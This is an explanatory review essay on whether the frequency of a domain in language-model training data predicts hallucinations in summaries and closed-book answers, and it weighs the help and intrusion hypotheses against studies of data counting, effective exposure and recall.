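# Does the frequency of a domain in training data predict how often language models hallucinate about it?

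## The question and the two opposite answers to it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, in which some domains (kinds of text or subject matter, such as news, medical papers or legislation) are far more common than others. People use language models to summarize documents from all of these domains, and the summaries sometimes contain hallucinations, which are statements that the document does not support. Researchers have not settled whether hallucinations are rarer or more common in the domains that are most common in the training data.

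Two opposite answers are plausible. According to the help hypothesis, greater exposure to a domain makes a model's summaries more faithful to their documents, because the model interprets the texts better. According to the intrusion hypothesis, greater exposure makes summaries less faithful, because material from training slips into them. In the best-known direct study, *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024) found more errors in summaries of news, the more familiar domain, than in summaries of medical and legal texts. They suggested that the model was adding "content implicit in its weights", but left this explanation for later work to validate.

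### Pretraining, stored knowledge and summaries

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and pretraining is the first stage of setting them. The training procedure gives the model text from the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text provides only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false.

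Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model that makes "Riyadh" the most likely word after "The capital of Saudi Arabia is" predicts its training data better than one that favours "Dammam". A model stores a fact only in the sense that its weights make the fact's wording probable, since it contains no table of facts. Spelling follows consistent patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. Arbitrary facts that occur rarely, such as a pet's birthday (OpenAI's example), follow no pattern, so a model can get them right only if it has memorised them.

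Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, measured what a model retains by asking it questions without any reference text, a task they named closed-book question answering. Answering correctly is closed-book recall, because the answer can come only from the model's weights. Weights are also called parameters, so the knowledge stored in them is called "parametric knowledge".

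Summarising works differently. The user supplies a source document together with an instruction, which can be as short as "Summarize the above article", and the weights stay as they are. The model then writes the summary one word at a time. In the notation that Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, use, the probability of the next word is

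$$p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the document, $y_{<t}$ the part of the summary already written, and $\theta$ the weights. Both $x$ and $\theta$ shape every word. Nothing in the output marks which of the two contributed more, and for this reason the origin of an unsupported statement is hard to establish afterwards.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of error

A summary is faithful if the source document supports every statement in it, and factual if every statement is true of the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage that states that water has a smell and a model that writes that water is odourless. The model's statement is true but unfaithful, whereas repeating the passage's false claim would have been faithful.

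The word "hallucination" covers both kinds of failure. OpenAI defines it as a plausible but false statement, which suits answers from memory. Summaries are usually judged against the source document instead. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, counts an unsupported statement in a summary as hallucinated even if it is factually correct. The choice of definition matters here because correct stored knowledge can make a summary more factual but less faithful to the document.

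Unfaithful statements can be intrinsic or extrinsic errors, a distinction that *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied to summaries. An intrinsic error misrepresents information in the document, while an extrinsic error adds information that the document does not contain. One test article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error because it wrongly combined a name and an office from the article. Another changed Goldsmith's name to "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic and false. A third placed the election in 2016, which is correct but also extrinsic because the article gave no year.

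Researchers disagree about whether a true addition to a summary should count as an error. Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting one where it improves the summary, since human writers also bring in background knowledge. Bao and colleagues label true additions "benign" and reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are not factual. Ramprasad and colleagues count true additions as extrinsic errors, but record separately whether each extrinsic error is true, false or out of date, as when a summary gives a former president the title of president. All of these additions are errors under the standard of faithfulness, though how much they harm a reader varies widely.

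*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines the two terms differently. It calls a hallucination extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic if it contradicts the supplied text or is merely unsupported by it. The correct "2016" in the Goldsmith summary, which is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, would be intrinsic under these definitions. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

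### The chain of premises

Both hypotheses rest on the same first two steps and part company at the third:

- (1) Frequent domains leave more stored knowledge in the weights.
- (2) The model draws on that knowledge even when a source document is in front of it.
- (3a) The knowledge helps the model to interpret the document correctly, so errors fall.
- (3b) The knowledge adds content that the document lacks, so errors rise.

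Both hypotheses depend on premises 1 and 2. If either premise is false, any difference between domains needs another cause, such as some domains' documents being harder to summarise.

For individual facts, premise 1 has good support. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small models pretrained on a single open corpus of 97 million web documents and counted the documents that answered each test question. In closed-book tests, accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than fifty such documents as on questions with one to five. (The smallest models, with about 561 million weights, showed no such rise and could recall almost nothing.) But the premise is about domains, and a domain such as local news can fill a large part of a corpus while most of its facts appear only once or twice. The premise therefore needs separate evidence about domains.

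Premise 2 holds more in some circumstances than in others. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which models answered open-ended questions from a set of supplied sentences. It assumes that every response mixes the supplied text with parametric knowledge, and it classes as parametric any sentence that the supplied text does not entail. This rule can overstate the support for premise 2, because such a sentence may also be a fabrication with no counterpart in the training corpus.

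There is also evidence in the other direction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues, who found across six models that a supplied passage suppresses stored knowledge even when the passage is irrelevant. In over 60 per cent of cases, the models no longer gave an answer they had produced correctly from memory. The same paper describes two ways stored knowledge can still prevail over the passage. Attention heads, which carry material over from the passage, may fail to retain it during generation, or the feed-forward layers may overwrite it with knowledge from the weights.

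### Why familiarity might help

The case for premise 3a predates large language models. *Machine Reading with Background Knowledge* (Nakashole and Mitchell, 2016) compares two sentences that differ only in their last word, "Alice caught the butterfly with the spots" and "Alice caught the butterfly with the net". To work out that the spots belong to the butterfly and that Alice used the net, a reader must already know that butterflies can have spots and that nets catch things. Texts in every domain leave out many such facts, and a system that cannot supply them will attach properties to the wrong things, which in a summary is an intrinsic error.

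Gu and colleagues offer similar, more modern evidence. They gave models the passage containing the answer and compared questions whose answers also appeared in the pretraining corpus with questions whose answers did not. One of their largest models matched the reference answer exactly on 72 per cent of the first group and 61 per cent of the second. When another language model judged correctness more leniently, the gap shrank to about four points, with scores of 78 and 74 per cent. The task required short answers rather than summaries. The model may also have sometimes recalled answers in the first group instead of finding them in the passage, which would raise accuracy without any improvement in interpretation.

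*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with premise 3a. It describes small models pretrained in matched pairs, one on ordinary text and one on a copy in which placeholders replaced the names of people, places and other entities. The placeholder models lost nearly all closed-book recall, but they did better than the ordinary models when the information was in the supplied text, where names were also replaced. At 1.7 billion weights and 20 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text, the placeholder model answered 56.7 per cent of questions correctly on SQuAD, a reading test, and the ordinary model answered 49.8 per cent. On a test of detecting hallucinations, the placeholder model scored 80.3 and the ordinary model 70.4.

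Replacing names removes most of what a model could learn about particular people and places, but the model can still learn that nets catch butterflies. If facts about named entities helped a model read well, removing them should have made it read worse. The experiment is therefore evidence against the usefulness of those facts, but it provides little evidence about the general knowledge in Nakashole and Mitchell's example. Training on a domain supplies both kinds of knowledge, and they may not affect summaries in the same way.

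### Why familiarity might hurt

The correct "2016" in the Goldsmith summary is the clearest example of premise 3b. A pretrained system produced it, and Maynez and colleagues attributed it to the world knowledge such systems absorb from large amounts of background text.

Chae and colleagues state the premise in terms of domains. They hypothesise that a document's topic pushes the model towards wording that is common in that domain, at the expense of the document's details. In their example, an article quoted a representative of the Scottish Chambers of Commerce as saying that many Scottish businesses would have a successful 2017. One summarisation method produced the statement that the organisation had "issued a warning about the outlook for the economy". Chae and colleagues attribute the word "warning" to its frequency in economic texts in the training data.

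Their remedy makes the idea measurable. They choose each word of the summary by the score

$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, x_{dom}, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, u_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid x_{dom}, y_{<t})$$

where $x_{dom}$ is a few keywords standing for the domain and $\phi$ is a second, smaller model that sees those keywords but not the whole document. The subtracted term penalises words that the domain alone makes likely. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $u_t$ switches it on only where the summarising model is uncertain. On BBC articles, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 60.0 to 60.8. The gain is statistically significant and very small, so either domain-typical wording causes few of the errors or the penalty catches few of the cases.

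### How both can be true

Premises 3a and 3b can both be true. Familiarity with a domain could reduce intrinsic errors, because the model interprets the text better, and increase extrinsic errors, because the model has more information to add. The effect on the total would then depend on the initial mix of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that familiarity halves intrinsic errors and doubles extrinsic ones. If a model makes 8 intrinsic and 2 extrinsic errors per hundred sentences in an unfamiliar domain, familiarity lowers the total from 10 to 8. If it starts with 4 intrinsic and 6 extrinsic errors, the total rises from 10 to 14.

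The mix does vary this much in practice. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, 64 per cent of the best system's summaries contained an extrinsic error and 17 per cent an intrinsic one. Part of the imbalance came from the training examples, which were one-sentence introductions by BBC journalists. Of these introductions, 73 per cent added material absent from the article. The mix looks different in newer models. *HALoGEN* examined 100 unfaithful summary statements by hand and found only 17 extrinsic errors, 11 of them from one small model, OLMo 7B Instruct. If a model seldom adds material, a modest reduction in intrinsic errors could outweigh a large relative increase in extrinsic ones.

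Both effects may also be visible in a comparison by Maynez and colleagues of two systems with the same design, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. The pretrained system produced more faithful summaries (26.9 per cent against 20.7). It also produced more summaries that were unfaithful but true (7.8 per cent against 4.6), as one would expect if it were adding correct background knowledge. However, extrinsic errors overall were slightly less common in the pretrained system, as were intrinsic errors, though neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is between pretraining and no pretraining, a much larger contrast than that between a frequent and a rare domain.

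Sorting errors by type helps to test the two hypotheses, but error types correspond only loosely to causes. The "warning" about the Scottish economy was an intrinsic error because it contradicted its source, and Chae and colleagues attribute it to intrusion. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), also lists biases in the training data among the causes of intrinsic errors. A high rate of intrinsic errors in a familiar domain would therefore not refute the intrusion hypothesis, and a low rate might only mean that the domain's documents are easy to summarise.

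## What it means for a domain to be frequent in training data

Premise 1 is that models store more knowledge about frequent domains in their weights. Whether that is true depends on what "frequent" means. Researchers use the word for at least five different counts, and a domain can rank high on one and low on another.

### Kinds of frequency

Take medicine as an example. Its frequency in a pretraining corpus could mean any of these:

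- the domain's share of the corpus, which is the number of tokens in medical texts divided by the number of tokens in all texts
- the number of documents on a medical topic, such as asthma
- the number of mentions of an entity (a named person, place or thing), such as the drug salbutamol
- the number of times the corpus states a single fact, such as that salbutamol relaxes the muscles of the airways
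- the number of times an exact sequence of words occurs, such as "relaxes the muscles of the airways"

Summarisation involves another kind of exposure, because the training data may include the source document itself and perhaps a published summary of it. This can happen in rare domains as well as common ones, but not with documents written after the developer collected the training data. A comparison of old news articles with new medical papers would therefore mix the effects of exposure to the domain and exposure to the document.

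The word "domain" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a topic or a format. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) classifies web pages separately by each. Health is a topic and a news article is a format, so a newspaper report of a drug trial belongs to both. The two labels are almost independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete overlap). Comparing "news" with "medicine" therefore compares a format with a topic, and a model can learn medical facts from news articles.

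### A large domain with rarely repeated facts

To see how far the counts can diverge, suppose that each document states exactly one fact and that a domain's documents are spread evenly over its facts.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct facts | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Documents per fact | 2 | 100 |

Domain A is ten times larger than domain B, but each fact in B appears 50 times as often in the training data. School chemistry is probably like B because every textbook repeats the same reactions, while local news is probably like A.

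The two hypotheses depend on different counts. If familiarity helps because the model has learned a domain's vocabulary and conventions, the volume of text should matter most, and A is the more familiar domain. Volume should also matter for the intrusion Chae and colleagues describe, in which typical wording such as "warning" replaces the document's content. But if the model inserts a specific remembered fact, such as the year of an election, repetition should matter more, and the model has more such facts to insert in B. A study that ranks domains by size alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

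### Counting in an open corpus

Researchers can directly count how often a domain appears when a developer publishes the corpus. Older open corpora include C4 (305 gigabytes of filtered English web text), the Pile (825 gigabytes from 22 sources) and RedPajama, which follows the training data recipe of Meta's first LLaMA model using public data. Newer ones include *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which has 24 trillion tokens and labels documents with subject codes compatible with the Dewey Decimal System, and Dolma 3 (2025), the corpus behind the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models.

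Reading through a trillion tokens for every query would take far too long. The usual solution is a suffix array, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built for C4, the Pile, RedPajama and an earlier version of Dolma. A suffix is the stretch of text that runs from a given position to the end. The program takes the suffix at every position, sorts all the suffixes alphabetically, and stores only the list of starting positions in that order. For the invented text "the court ruled that the court erred", the sorted list looks like this:

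| Row | Starting position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | court erred |
| 2 | 2 | court ruled that the court erred |
| 3 | 7 | erred |
| 4 | 3 | ruled that the court erred |
| 5 | 4 | that the court erred |
| 6 | 5 | the court erred |
| 7 | 1 | the court ruled that the court erred |

Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other. To count "the court", the program starts at the middle row, row 4, which begins with "ruled". Since "ruled" comes before "the court" in the alphabet, any match must lie in rows 5 to 7. The middle of these, row 6, is a match. The program then checks the rows on either side and finds that row 7 matches but row 5 does not. The phrase therefore occurs 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 times.

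Each step of this binary search halves the rows that remain, so about 40 steps are enough to find one edge of a block in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues' engine counts a phrase's occurrences there in less than 20 milliseconds on average, but its index takes up 3.5 times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a compressed index 44 per cent as large as the text. Queries are slower, but the smaller index allowed them to cover 46 terabytes of text, including three complete web crawls from early 2025.

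These tools count strings of characters or tokens, which only imperfectly measures how often a fact appears. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) looked up pieces of a question about the Communist Manifesto in RedPajama. "Manifesto" occurs about 1.6 million times in the parts of the corpus they searched, including references to other manifestos, while "for the Communist" occurs about 56,000 times. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also splits "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto", so a search for three-token sequences may match a single word.

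Exact matching also misses restatements. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built to trace a model's output back to its training text. The test used code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match, and on snippets of more than 15 tokens OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Paraphrasing should cause the same problem in ordinary prose.

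Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, came closer to counting facts. They ran an entity linker, which recognises each entity under its various names, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. When they read one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and a further 27 per cent contained something relevant. These counts may therefore overstate how often a fact is repeated by about threefold. They are still better than counts of one entity, because among questions whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times, the number of documents mentioning either entity alone did not correlate with the models' accuracy.

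Exposure to a particular document is easier to check. Xu and colleagues cut a test passage into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and calculate

$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of pieces found in the corpus}}{\text{number of pieces}}$$

They call a passage clean if $\eta$ is below 20 per cent and dirty if it is at least 80 per cent. They found contamination of up to 40 per cent in the SQuAD reading test. The same calculation would work for any document in a summarisation test if the corpus is open.

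### Proxies for a closed corpus

Most developers do not publish their training corpora. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists its model's training data source by source, but reports that developers commonly disclose only the total number of tokens. When a corpus is not disclosed, researchers rely on proxies for how often the model saw a domain in training.

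One proxy is a count from a different, open corpus. Kandpal and colleagues estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up those from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. This has some justification, because when they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. But trivia questions mostly concern well-known people and places, and the agreement may be weaker for clinical trials or state legislation. Scaled-up counts also keep the open corpus's mix of domains.

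For academic subjects, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use the number of works that OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature, lists on a topic. Their 24 topics range from millions of works to fewer than 50. They acknowledge that this number mixes the two quantities that the invented example separates: how many facts a topic has and how often the literature repeats each one. They assume that the frequency $f$ of a single fact grows with the number of works $S$ as

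$$f \propto S^{\delta}, \qquad \delta < 1$$

because a new paper usually brings new facts as well as repeating old ones. If $\delta$ were 0.5, for instance, a topic with 100 times as many papers would repeat each fact only 10 times as often. Their data do not allow them to measure $\delta$ separately. Another weakness is that a catalogue lists papers whether or not a model could have read them. Many are behind paywalls, which the crawler that collected papers for Olmo 3 does not bypass.

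General word-frequency lists are the simplest proxy for a domain's frequency in training data. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a list compiled from web pages, Wikipedia and news to measure how often countries' names appear. The same measure can be used for open and closed models, but the paper warns that the list may differ from a given model's training data. A word list also cannot distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the American state, or show what information the corpus contains about either.

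Wikipedia page views, another common proxy, measure how many people read about something, whereas a model's exposure depends on how much people have written about it. A pop singer can attract far more views than an enzyme that appears in thousands of papers. Views also change with the news, so this year's count may poorly reflect how often a topic appears in a corpus collected two years ago.

Researchers can also give a model the title of an article and measure how much of the text it reproduces. This is the only one of these proxies that examines the model itself, and it bears directly on whether a given document was in the training data. However, it measures memorisation, which depends on the size of the model as well as on exposure. A model may have been trained on an article without being able to reproduce it, or may refuse to reproduce it because of copyright. It may also correctly predict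 much of a formulaic text that was not in its training data. The method is also circular as a test of premise 1, because it infers exposure from stored knowledge.

### How much of the web each domain fills

Wettig and colleagues published some of the most detailed figures on how much web text falls into each domain. They trained small classifiers to categorise 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after removing junk and duplicates. They then applied two widely used quality filters separately, keeping the roughly 30 billion highest-scoring tokens from each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages higher for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores text higher if it resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table shows percentages for the categories closest to news, medicine and law.

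| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Health (topic) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| News article (format) | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Academic writing (format) | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Legal notice (format) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

News articles take up more than three times as much text as academic writing before filtering, but less than academic writing after either filter. Ramprasad and colleagues treat news as the more familiar domain, which fits the unfiltered web, but a model trained on filtered text may have been trained on more academic writing than news. Academic writing covers all subjects, so medical papers are only part of it. Legislation has no category of its own. The scheme places the legislative process under politics,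 and its category for legal notices covers documents such as privacy policies and terms of service.

A domain's share also depends on the corpus. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian-Portuguese model for which law is not a rare domain. Legal and legislative documents make up 24 per cent of its training text, compared with 3.1 per cent for crime and law in the Common Crawl sample.

### From raw share to effective exposure

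What matters for the weights is the text that the model actually trains on, including repetitions. If $D_k$ is the set of documents that state fact $k$, and $n_s(d)$ is the number of times that training stage $s$ goes through document $d$, the effective exposure to the fact is

$$E_k = \sum_{s} \sum_{d \in D_k} n_s(d)$$

For a document that the developer filters out, $n_s(d)$ is zero. A count over the raw web treats it as one for every document.

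In *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), simple filters for spam, language and length cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut those to 9.7 billion. Two thirds of the filtered documents were exact copies of others, so a raw count greatly overstates exposure to widely copied text. Removing duplicates has much less effect on a fact that many writers have stated in their own words.

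The developers then put some repetition back. They trained many small models on different mixtures of sources and topics, and used the results to choose proportions that improved scores on a set of tests. Web pages fell from 87 per cent of the available tokens to 76 per cent of the training mix. Code rose from 1.5 to 6.9 per cent because the mix contains about three times as many code tokens as the original collection. Within each web topic, pages with high quality scores could appear up to seven times. In one illustration, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are dropped and the top 5 per cent appear seven times each. Two domains with equal raw shares could therefore have very different shares of the training mix if one consists of polished explanations and the other of forum posts.

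Later stages of training change the proportions again. After pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining total. About two thirds of this text was mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning and instructions. Small amounts of text can have large effects at this stage. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues continued training on 5 billion tokens of mathematical text mixed with other data, and the model's score on a school mathematics test rose by 38 points. The sum above weights late and early tokens equally, so it probably understates the influence of these stages.

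Midtraining can also teach reading comprehension separately from facts. Olmo 3's midtraining mix included 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia passages rewritten as exercises in which the model answers questions about a supplied text. In a trial run, a similar set of exercises raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points, with most of the gain on tests that supply a passage. Such practice could make the model more faithful to encyclopaedic documents, even though Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up only 0.04 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

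## Frequency and errors when a model answers from memory

Premise 1, that models store more knowledge about frequent domains in their weights, is easiest to test when the model is given no document. When a model answers from memory, a hallucination is a false answer. Gu and colleagues found that small models answered more accurately when more training documents contained the answer. Other studies found the same pattern in much larger models, both for individual facts and for academic topics. None of these studies compares whole domains such as news and medicine, so their evidence about premise 1 is limited.

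The way models learn is one reason to expect this pattern. Each occurrence of a fact adjusts the weights, so training reinforces common facts far more than rare ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that later adjustments for common material often overwrite what little a model has learned about a rare fact.

### Counting the relevant documents, then removing them

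Kandpal and colleagues released one of the first large tests in 2022. They tested GPT-Neo models (125 million to 20 billion weights), trained on a public corpus called the Pile, and BLOOM models (560 million to 176 billion weights), trained on a public multilingual corpus called ROOTS. They compared accuracy with the number of relevant documents in the training corpus, meaning those that mention both a question's subject and its answer. Each prompt gave four sample questions with their answers before the test question. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one on a list of accepted answers.

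Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest BLOOM model answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 were. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Results were similar on Natural Questions, a second question set.

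Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using Natural Questions items that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. They compared one person's answer with those of the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suggest that questions about rare entities tend to ask for simple facts, and that the Wikipedia articles on them are shorter. The comparison shows that rare facts are no harder to find on a page. Because people could see the text, it does not show whether rare facts are harder to remember for some reason other than their rarity.

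A retraining experiment provides stronger evidence, because it changes the training data and keeps the questions the same. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to any of these questions, about 30 per cent of C4, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than the old one on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did about equally badly on questions that originally had few.

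The new model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues responded by looking only at the affected questions, but this does not correct for the shorter training. To do that, they would need to compare the drop in accuracy on those questions with the drop on questions whose documents stayed in the corpus. Still, the drop on common facts was large and the general decline was slight, so the missing documents probably explain most of the drop. The experiment is good evidence that training on documents about a fact makes a model more likely to answer questions about it correctly. Because the researchers deleted all of a fact's documents, it does not show what would happen if a model trained on half as many.

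Kandpal and colleagues also describe similar results from Mallen and colleagues (2023), who used an entity's popularity on Wikipedia instead of counting its appearances in a corpus. Models were much more accurate about popular entities than obscure ones, and giving them retrieved documents helped with the obscure ones.

### A formula for model size and topic size

Smith and colleagues tested topics instead of single facts. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, with four topics, from broad to narrow, in each of six fields. The health topics, for example, were "Health", "Infectious disease", "Malaria prevention" and "Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria". As a proxy for exposure, they used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, which ranged from 8.6 million for "Energy" to 32 for "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913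 of the 9,120 references requested.

An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications. Matching details raised the reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. Another language model then scored the work's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (not relevant). The quality of a reference is the product of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1.

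Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked its accuracy. The service agreed with human reviewers on 94.4 per cent of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, so its errors could make the models look slightly worse than they are, but not better.

Smith and colleagues fitted a formula to 3,661 references from 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights:

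$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $S$ is the number of works on the topic and $P$ is the number of weights in billions. (They do not state the unit of $P$, but if it counted single weights, the formula would predict almost perfect quality for every model.) The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 8 billion weights and a topic with 1,200,000 works, such as climate change, the sum in brackets is

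$$1.48 \times 0.903 + 0.46 \times 6.079 - 5.19 = -1.06$$

and $\sigma(-1.06)$ is about 0.26. The same calculation for a larger model and a smaller topic gives these predictions:

| Model size | Climate change (1,200,000 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Topic size makes a large difference here only because the two topics differ so much in size. Having 100 times as many works on a topic improves quality about as much as using a model with four times as many weights. Model size alone explains 42.1 per cent of the variation in quality between combinations of model and topic, and topic size explains a further 17.8 per cent.

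The remaining 40 per cent includes large differences between models of the same size. For example, the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average scores of 0.32 and 0.05. The published margins of error are too narrow because they treat the 384 combinations as independent, even though they come from only 16 models and 24 topics.

The shape of $\sigma$ matters for premise 1 because the curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The formula therefore predicts a strong effect of topic size only for models that are neither very poor nor very good at recalling references. Across all 38 models, the median rank correlation between topic size and quality was 0.55. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and had the highest average quality (0.85), it was 0.02. Most topics were easy enough for this model that topic size made little difference, although it scored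 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on dropout in rural areas. Topic size may therefore be a poorer guide to errors in the strongest models, except on very obscure topics.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with a theory of how models store facts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has separate dimensions to hold them, so the representations overlap. Recalling one concept then picks up interference from others, much as a faint radio station picks up its neighbours. In the theory, a model recalls concept $i$ if

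$$f_i^{\,\beta_s} > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $f_i$ is how often the concept occurs in training, $\beta_s$ is a constant that sets how quickly its signal grows with repetition, and $N$ is the number of dimensions available for facts. More repetition strengthens the signal and a larger model reduces the interference. If both follow power laws, their logarithms add, which gives the sum inside $\sigma$. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this theory but don't single it out.

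When the weakest models lacked knowledge, they seem to have defaulted to very common names and titles. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. These errors resemble the intrusion of typical wording that Chae and colleagues describe in summaries. But they also complicate the intrusion hypothesis, because here common material appears most often where the model has the least knowledge.

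### A small topic also offers fewer correct answers

The number of works on a topic measures both a model's exposure to it and, roughly, how many correct references are available. When a model lists ten references on climate change, it can choose the ten it remembers best from more than a million works. Ten references on dropout prevention in rural areas would be almost a third of the 32 works in OpenAlex. If a model could accurately recall 1 per cent of the papers on every topic, it would have 12,000 to choose from on climate change and probably none on rural dropout, even though it remembered papers on both topics equally well.

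There may be more papers on the topic than the 32 OpenAlex counted, because it searched titles and abstracts for the topic's wording and missed papers that describe the same subject in other words. A model could also list real papers on a neighbouring subject, such as school dropout in general. If the judge found all of them partly relevant, the list could score up to 0.5 without containing anything false. So DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.43 on rural dropout could come from accurate references slightly off the topic as well as invented ones.

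Smith and colleagues partly addressed this problem by refitting the formula with a simpler score, which recorded only whether each title belonged to a real paper. The coefficient for topic size was 0.52, slightly higher than before, so models invent more titles on smaller topics. This does not settle whether the cause is weaker memory of each paper or fewer papers to choose from.

The papers that the models recalled correctly provide evidence that does not depend on the size of a topic, because it concerns individual papers. If exposure matters, small models should recall mainly highly cited papers, since citations repeat their titles and author names throughout the literature, and larger models should also recall less cited ones. Smith and colleagues found this pattern in ten models. The median number of citations was 2,419 for papers that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 recalled and 806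 for those that its 405-billion-weight version recalled. This evidence is still indirect, because the models could list any papers and may tend to list famous ones even when they can recall others.

The choice of topics is another problem for premise 1, because in each of the six fields the topics with the most works are also the broadest. The study therefore compares broad topics with narrow ones, such as health with bed nets, rather than domains of similar breadth but different frequency, such as news and legislation. A model could do badly on narrow topics in every field and still do equally well in all six fields overall.

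The same ambiguity affects Smith and colleagues' estimate of how large a model would need to be to do well on rare topics, because they assume that the low scores come from weak memory and not from a shortage of papers to name. They calculate that scoring 0.90 on rural dropout would require about 50 trillion weights, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far above the 405 billion weights of the largest model in the fit.

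### Facts that appear only once

OpenAI's researchers proved that a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, for example, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

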